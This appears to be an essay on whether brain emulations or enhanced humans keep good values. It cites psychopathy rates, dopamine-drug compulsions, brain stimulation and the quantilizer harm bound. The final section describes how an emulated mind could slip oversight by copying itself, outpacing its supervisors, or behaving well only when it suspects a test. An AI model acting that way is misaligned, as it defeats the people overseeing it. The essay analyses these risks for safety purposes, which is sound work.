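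In 1945 the US Army psychiatrist Douglas Kelley examined the Nazi leaders awaiting trial at Nuremberg and judged nearly all of them sane. The psychologist Gustave Gilbert, who tested the same prisoners, thought some of them were psychopaths. Even if Gilbert was right, an engineer who screened only for illness would have accepted most of these men as sources of healthy values.

### Psychopathy inside the healthy range

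Psychopathy is a pattern of shallow emotion, manipulation and lack of remorse, often combined with impulsive or criminal behaviour. Some people with psychopathy commit no crimes and do well at work, so they could easily end up in a sample of healthy volunteers.

Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend on how researchers measure it. The standard instrument is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A clinician uses an interview and case files to score 20 items from 0 to 2, and the usual threshold is 30 out of 40. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 16 samples with 11,497 people and estimated a prevalence of 4.5 per cent. Studies that used the PCL-R or its short version averaged 1.2 per cent, while those that used other methods, mostly questionnaires, averaged 5.4 per cent.

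The rate varied at least as much with the group sampled. It was 1.9 per cent in community samples, 8.1 per cent among university students and 12.9 per cent in organisations, though this last figure comes from only three studies with 668 people. In studies that reported the sexes separately, the rates were 7.9 per cent for men and 2.9 per cent for women.

The low PCL-R figure may be the wrong one for an engineer. Robert Hare developed the checklist in prisons, and people score points on it for juvenile delinquency and for breaking parole. A ruthless person whom the police have never caught therefore scores lower than an equally ruthless convict, and is more likely to be on a list of exceptional thinkers.

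Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, applied six definitions of psychopathy to personality questionnaires filled in by 682 people. About 0.55 per cent (roughly four people) met the stricter definitions, and about 1.65 per cent met the looser ones. The true rate could be higher, because psychology students recruited their own friends and relatives for the sample, and manipulative people may not describe themselves accurately.

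These definitions create a problem for the proposal because they count how many relevant traits differ from the average by at least 1 SD in the psychopathic direction. On a bell curve, about one person in six is that far out on any given trait, so only the combination is rare. Some theories of psychopathy also include useful traits such as fearlessness and resistance to stress. An engineer could therefore copy fearlessness from a mountaineer, bluntness from a good editor and indifference to convention from an inventor, and each edit would bring the emulation closer to a psychopathic profile, even though none of the three people is a psychopath.

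Some supporters of human enhancement would tolerate a few psychopaths among the enhanced, because everyone else could keep them in check. That may be reasonable for 10,000 different people. At a rate of 1.2 per cent, about 120 would be psychopaths, outnumbered 82 to 1. But if an engineer chooses one person at random and runs 10,000 copies, there is a 1.2 per cent chance that all of them are psychopaths. One supporter suggested handing over to about ten enhanced clones of himself, each edited differently so that they wouldn't all go wrong in the same way. The different edits would give the group some protection against a bad edit, but wouldn't protect it against a fault in the original person.

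### The range of one person

An edit can also replace one good character with another. Suppose people average 50 on a scale of boldness, with an SD of 10. A cautious accountant scores 40, and her score has stayed between 37 and 43 throughout her adult life. An engineer raises her emulation's score to 60. The new score is ordinary for a human, since about one healthy person in six is at least that bold, but it is 20 points above her usual score, from which she had never varied by more than 3.

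Her employer trusts her because she has handled other people's money honestly for 20 years. Those years are evidence about how she behaves with a boldness of around 40. She may have stayed honest because she has firm principles, or partly because she was afraid of being caught, and her employer never had to find out which. People who already score 60 can't settle how she would behave at 60, because the honest ones have had a lifetime of learning to resist temptations that she was too timid to notice.

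An engineer could instead keep each parameter within the range this person has had in her own life. That would preserve more of the evidence for her honesty, but it would limit the improvement to something like her best days. It also isn't a complete safeguard, because most people's own range includes drunkenness, exhaustion and adolescence.

To learn what a change would do to one person's motives, researchers have to observe the same people before and after something alters their brains, because comparisons between people can't show this. Most of the evidence comes from patients.

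### Dopamine drugs and new compulsions

Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and the pursuit of rewards. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors. Some patients on these drugs develop impulse-control disorders. They gamble away their savings, shop or eat compulsively, or become preoccupied with sex.

The DOMINION study looked for these four disorders in 3,090 patients. Its raters didn't know which drugs each patient was taking (Weintraub, Koester and Potenza, 2010, *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*). According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, a drug manufacturer supported the work, and the team selected patients at random during scheduled visits to clinics in the United States and Canada.

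The medical news service MDedge reported from a conference that 17 per cent of the patients on agonists had at least one of the disorders, compared with 7 per cent of the others. Compulsive buying affected 7.2 per cent compared with 2.9 per cent, and binge eating 5.6 per cent compared with 1.7 per cent. If the drugs caused the whole difference, they gave a new compulsion to about one in ten of the patients who took them. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, at 15.4 per cent compared with 6.9 per cent.

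DOMINION recorded each patient's state only once, and nobody had assigned the drugs at random. Younger patients are more prone to these disorders, and doctors have tended to give them agonists, so age could explain part of the gap. A single visit also misses people whose compulsions have passed or haven't yet begun. Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use*, followed patients for five years, and almost half had been affected by the end. Higher doses and longer treatment were both associated with more compulsions, which makes it much more likely that the drugs are a cause.

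Patients often don't report the change. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease* describes research in which few patients mentioned impulse control problems until an interviewer asked. An engineer who wants to know whether an edit has altered someone's motives should therefore ask people who knew her well beforehand, as well as asking her.

These patients' brains had lost cells that an emulation of a healthy person would still have. But the disease suggests how a value that is right for one part of the brain can be wrong for another. Parkinson's does more damage to the dopamine pathway for movement than to the one for reward, so a dose that brings the first back towards normal may overstimulate the second. An engineer who adjusted dopamine everywhere to correct one region could cause the same problem. Healthy volunteers don't take agonists for years, but people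 with restless legs do, and some of them have developed the same compulsions.

### Brain stimulation and antidepressants

Deep brain stimulation is a closer parallel to an edit because doctors can switch it on and off. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man with obsessive–compulsive disorder who had never cared much about music. After surgeons implanted electrodes in his brain, he developed a passion for Johnny Cash and listened to almost nothing else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. This single case suggests that an electrical change in a small area of the brain can create a new preference that the person experiences as his own.

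Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation changes someone's personality. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients before and after surgery, and 19 said afterwards that they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Lewis and colleagues (2015) asked patients and caregivers about personality a year after surgery. About 22 per cent of the patients reported a change, compared with 44 per cent of the caregivers.

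On the other side, Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that ethicists were writing more and more about changes to personality and identity, relying on very few first-hand studies and many single cases. They did not conclude that the changes never happen.

The interviews have weaknesses. Schüpbach's 29 patients had no comparison group, and someone who can suddenly walk properly again may feel unlike herself because of that rather than because of the electrodes in her brain. Patients also usually reduce their dopamine drugs after surgery, which can change their behaviour too. The studies show that some people change, but not how many change because of the stimulation.

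Trials of antidepressants give cleaner evidence, because researchers can assign the drugs at random. Tony Tang and colleagues (2009) treated 240 depressed patients with the antidepressant paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. Among patients whose depression had improved equally, those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism (the tendency to worry and feel bad) and 3.5 times as much change in extraversion as those on the placebo. So relief from depression doesn't explain the whole change, though some of these patients may have been returning to the personality they had before they fell ill.

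That explanation doesn't fit healthy volunteers. Brian Knutson and colleagues (1998) gave 51 of them either paroxetine or a placebo for four weeks. The people on the drug became less hostile and behaved more cooperatively while solving a puzzle with a partner. The study was small and short, but it suggests that a modest chemical change can alter how a healthy person treats others, in this case for the better.

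### Whether values change smoothly with the brain

Some people who would rather enhance humans than build artificial minds cleverer than humans have a general argument for expecting good motives to survive moderate changes:

1. A mind's values are a fairly smooth function of its structure.
2. People who grow up in today's societies have fairly good values.
3. So somewhat modified people who grow up in somewhat modified societies will still have fairly good values.

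They compare creating a mind with good values to archery. We drew the target of good values largely around where the human arrow had already landed, so shooting a similar arrow in a similar way is a decent strategy for hitting it again, whereas a mind built from scratch would be a very different arrow.

"Smooth" needs a more exact definition before anyone can test it. One option is that changing the brain by an amount *d* never changes the person's values by more than *L* × *d*, for some fixed number *L*. Small edits are safe if *L* is small, but with an enormous *L* a tiny edit could turn a kind person cruel and still satisfy the definition. The argument needs a modest *L*, and nobody has measured it.

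It also matters whether the effects of many small edits cancel out. Suppose an engineer makes 10,000 edits to improve someone's reasoning, and each also shifts her concern for other people by 0.001 SD. If the shifts go up or down at random, the total will typically be about 0.1 SD, too small to notice. If 55 per cent of them lower her concern and 45 per cent raise it, it falls by 1 SD. If they all lower it, it falls by 10 SD. Edits chosen to improve reasoning might well have no consistent effect on concern for others, but that is a guess about brains, and smoothness doesn't guarantee it.

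The evidence from drugs can't show whether each patient changes gradually or suddenly as the dose rises, because it consists of averages over a population. More of the drug goes with more compulsions, but this would also happen if every patient changed abruptly, each at a different dose. If the first of ten patients starts gambling at a dose of 1, the second at a dose of 2 and so on, the share who gamble rises steadily with the dose, even though each person goes from not gambling to gambling in one step.

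A better test compares how much drug each person absorbs with how impulsive that person is. Staubo, Fuskevåg and colleagues (2025), in *Impulse control and correlation to dopamine agonist serum concentrations*, took blood from 100 Parkinson's patients three times in one day. Total exposure to ropinirole correlated only weakly with a questionnaire score for impulse control (0.27), and total exposure to pramipexole hardly at all (0.03). The ropinirole correlation accounts for only about 7 per cent of the differences in how the patients ranked.

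The weak correlation doesn't prove that there are sudden jumps, because a smooth response that is steep in some people and shallow in others would also produce one. Sensitivity does seem to vary between people. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that those with compulsions were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before the disease. An *L* measured in one person could therefore be far too low for another.

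A person's values may also depend on how her brain reached its present state. Corvol and colleagues report that compulsions remained common in patients who cut their dose, even by more than half, though among those who stopped the drug the excess of compulsions was no longer statistically significant. The compulsions may have persisted because a habit outlasts the chemical change that started it, in which case restoring a parameter wouldn't necessarily restore the person's values. Or doctors may have cut the dose because a patient had started gambling, so that the group on reduced doses contained the worst cases to begin with. An engineer could tell these explanations apart in an emulation by reversing an edit and comparing the result with a copy from before it.

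The premise has some support. Most patients on agonists had no compulsion when interviewed for DOMINION, and people remain recognisably themselves through coffee, fevers and decades of ageing. Most kinds of change to a brain probably shift values gradually and a few shift them abruptly, but an engineer doesn't know which few.

The argument also assumes that enhanced people, besides having similar brains, grow up in families, go to existing schools and join existing institutions. Its supporters add that genetic enhancement would be slow, that no laboratory would control the people it produced, and that those people would still need food, air and the company of others. An emulation of an adult has had a human upbringing, but it then lives as software that its owner can copy, speed up and edit within days. In the ways that matter for power, it is more like an artificial mind than an enhanced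 child.

Beren Millidge, whose essay on enhancing humans prompted the argument, doubts even the biological version. He thinks increasing human intelligence creates a harder control problem than AI does, unless one simply assumes that humans and their enhanced descendants have some built-in access to human values. The continuity argument supports part of that assumption, but only for minds still close to ours.

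### The case against augmented emulations

In 2026, a critic of brain emulation used the drug evidence to argue against emulating a trustworthy person and then gradually increasing her intelligence until it was far beyond any human's. The critic argued that small biochemical changes already alter personality and thinking, and that making someone much more intelligent is a far larger intervention. Antidepressants, for example, change how people process emotions, and both Valium-type sedatives and a lost night's sleep make it harder to form new memories.

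The critic adds that much of this sensitivity is in the rules by which a brain changes with experience, the part of an emulation researchers know least about. If those rules were slightly wrong, the emulated person might seem like herself at first and then drift, like someone on a drug for years. On this view, she could be effectively drunk or insane before anybody tried to enhance her.

Some of the critic's argument is weaker than it sounds. One example is a common variant of the gene COMT, which affects how quickly the brain breaks down dopamine. Later, larger analyses have found that the variant has little or no effect on most tests of thinking. A small biochemical change also isn't necessarily a small change to the brain. Twenty milligrams of paroxetine is a tiny amount, but it reaches serotonin synapses throughout the brain. Changing 1 per cent of the neurons in one region could be a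 much smaller disturbance.

Many people are also far more intelligent than average without having an unusual character, so high intelligence and ordinary decency can go together in a human brain. But these people developed with their intelligence, whereas the critic's example is an adult whom engineers later change. The critic is probably right that the side effects on her motives will be hard to foresee. The critic's argument is strongest for intelligence beyond the human range, because there are no examples of decent people who have it.

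The critic also argues that engineers would find it easier to interpret changes in an artificial system whose design they control, and that nobody would wait for an enhanced emulation if better artificial systems were already available. The second point depends on timing and cost, and would hold even if every enhanced emulation had trustworthy motives.

### Choosing a person or assembling one

If nobody can predict how an edit will affect someone's motives, an engineer could leave the brain unedited and choose more carefully whom to emulate. A result from AI safety research gives an upper limit on how much that choice can go wrong.

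Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied agents that choose among many possible actions using a measure of success that omits something important. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action may find one that scores well because of that omission. Taylor proposed an alternative, the quantilizer, which starts from a known distribution of actions, such as those a human might take. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

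Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the original distribution. A quantilizer never chooses *a* with a probability greater than *D*(*a*)/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the harm that *a* does, and is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*),

where the sum is the expected harm of choosing from the original distribution. Picking from the top tenth therefore multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and picking from the top hundredth by at most 100, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

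The theorem requires only a distribution and a ranking, so the options can be people. An exchange with a reader under *when to use quantilization* gives the example of hiring a teacher at random from everyone above some level of performance. The mathematics also applies to choosing whom to emulate and to edited brains, though neither source uses it that way.

Suppose one person in a million would commit some terrible abuse if given a certain position. If an engineer ranks everyone by ability and picks at random from the top 1 in 1,000, the risk of choosing such a person is at most one in 1,000, however ability and wickedness are related. The risk reaches that limit only if every potential abuser is in the top group, and it stays at one in a million if ability is unrelated to the abuse.

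The guarantee is much less useful for common faults. Psychopathy has a rate of 1.2 per cent when measured by the PCL-R, so picking from the top tenth limits the risk of choosing a psychopath to 12 per cent. Picking from the top 1 in 1,000 gives a meaningless limit of 1,200 per cent, so she would have to test the candidates for psychopathy directly. Repeated selection also weakens the guarantee quickly. Keeping the best tenth of the remaining candidates in each of six rounds allows the expected harm to rise by up to a millionfold.

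The guarantee no longer holds if the engineer makes a new person by combining parameters from several people. *When to use quantilization* notes that there is no bound once a method can choose an option that had zero probability in the original distribution, and a combination of parameters that would never occur in a human brain has zero probability.

Combinations that are merely very rare have nearly the same problem. Suppose the sizes of two brain regions correlate at 0.8, and the engineer copies each size from a different person chosen at random. The result would have one region 2 SD above average and the other 2 SD below about 5 million times as often as real people do. For 3 SD each way, the ratio is about 2.6 quadrillion, and it grows without limit as the mismatch gets larger. If such mismatches damage someone's conscience, choosing only decent donors wouldn't bound the risk.

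A person assembled from several donors would not necessarily be dangerous, but the donors' good behaviour gives no guarantee of hers. The good behaviour of people in general gives at least a weak guarantee about a whole person chosen from among them. The drawback of leaving an emulation unedited is that it can be faster than its original but not otherwise more capable.

### Situations no human has faced

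The guarantee for a whole person is also incomplete. It limits harm only to a multiple of what a random person would do in the same position, and nobody knows how much harm a random person would do in a position that only an emulation could occupy.

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the long-term future, argued that human values may fail in unfamiliar situations. Machine-learning systems often work well on cases like those they trained on and badly on others, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. People who suddenly gained great power, or found themselves in a completely new setting, might discover that their moral ideas no longer applied or gave essentially random answers. Some part of their motivation might be unable to resist new options, such as a far more addictive video game, and they might meet arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.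 Dai was worried about what well-meaning AI systems might do to people, but all of these failures could happen without an AI.

Suppose an honest official believes in one person, one vote, and once emulated, she can make 10,000 copies of herself. If each copy gets a vote, she can win a local election by copying herself, but if the copies get none, 10,000 thinking people have no say in how they are governed. She still holds her principle, but she has never had to decide what counts as a person, and she may start to think that whichever answer suits her is right.

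Other restraints on her behaviour could weaken. A corrupt official normally needs colleagues who will cooperate or look away, and any of them might report her. An emulation that can staff a whole department with copies of herself depends much less on anyone else's consent. If she ran at 1,000 times normal speed, she would also have almost three years to think between daily meetings with her supervisors.

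All this applies even to an emulation whose parameters all match the original brain's, so checking them can't detect it. An engineer could learn something by comparing edited and unedited copies in simulated positions of power, though someone who suspects a test may behave better than she otherwise would. If both groups abuse the position equally often, the engineer has no reason to blame the edit. She would do better to limit the position's power, for instance by restricting how many copies anyone can make and giving outsiders the power to stop the emulation.
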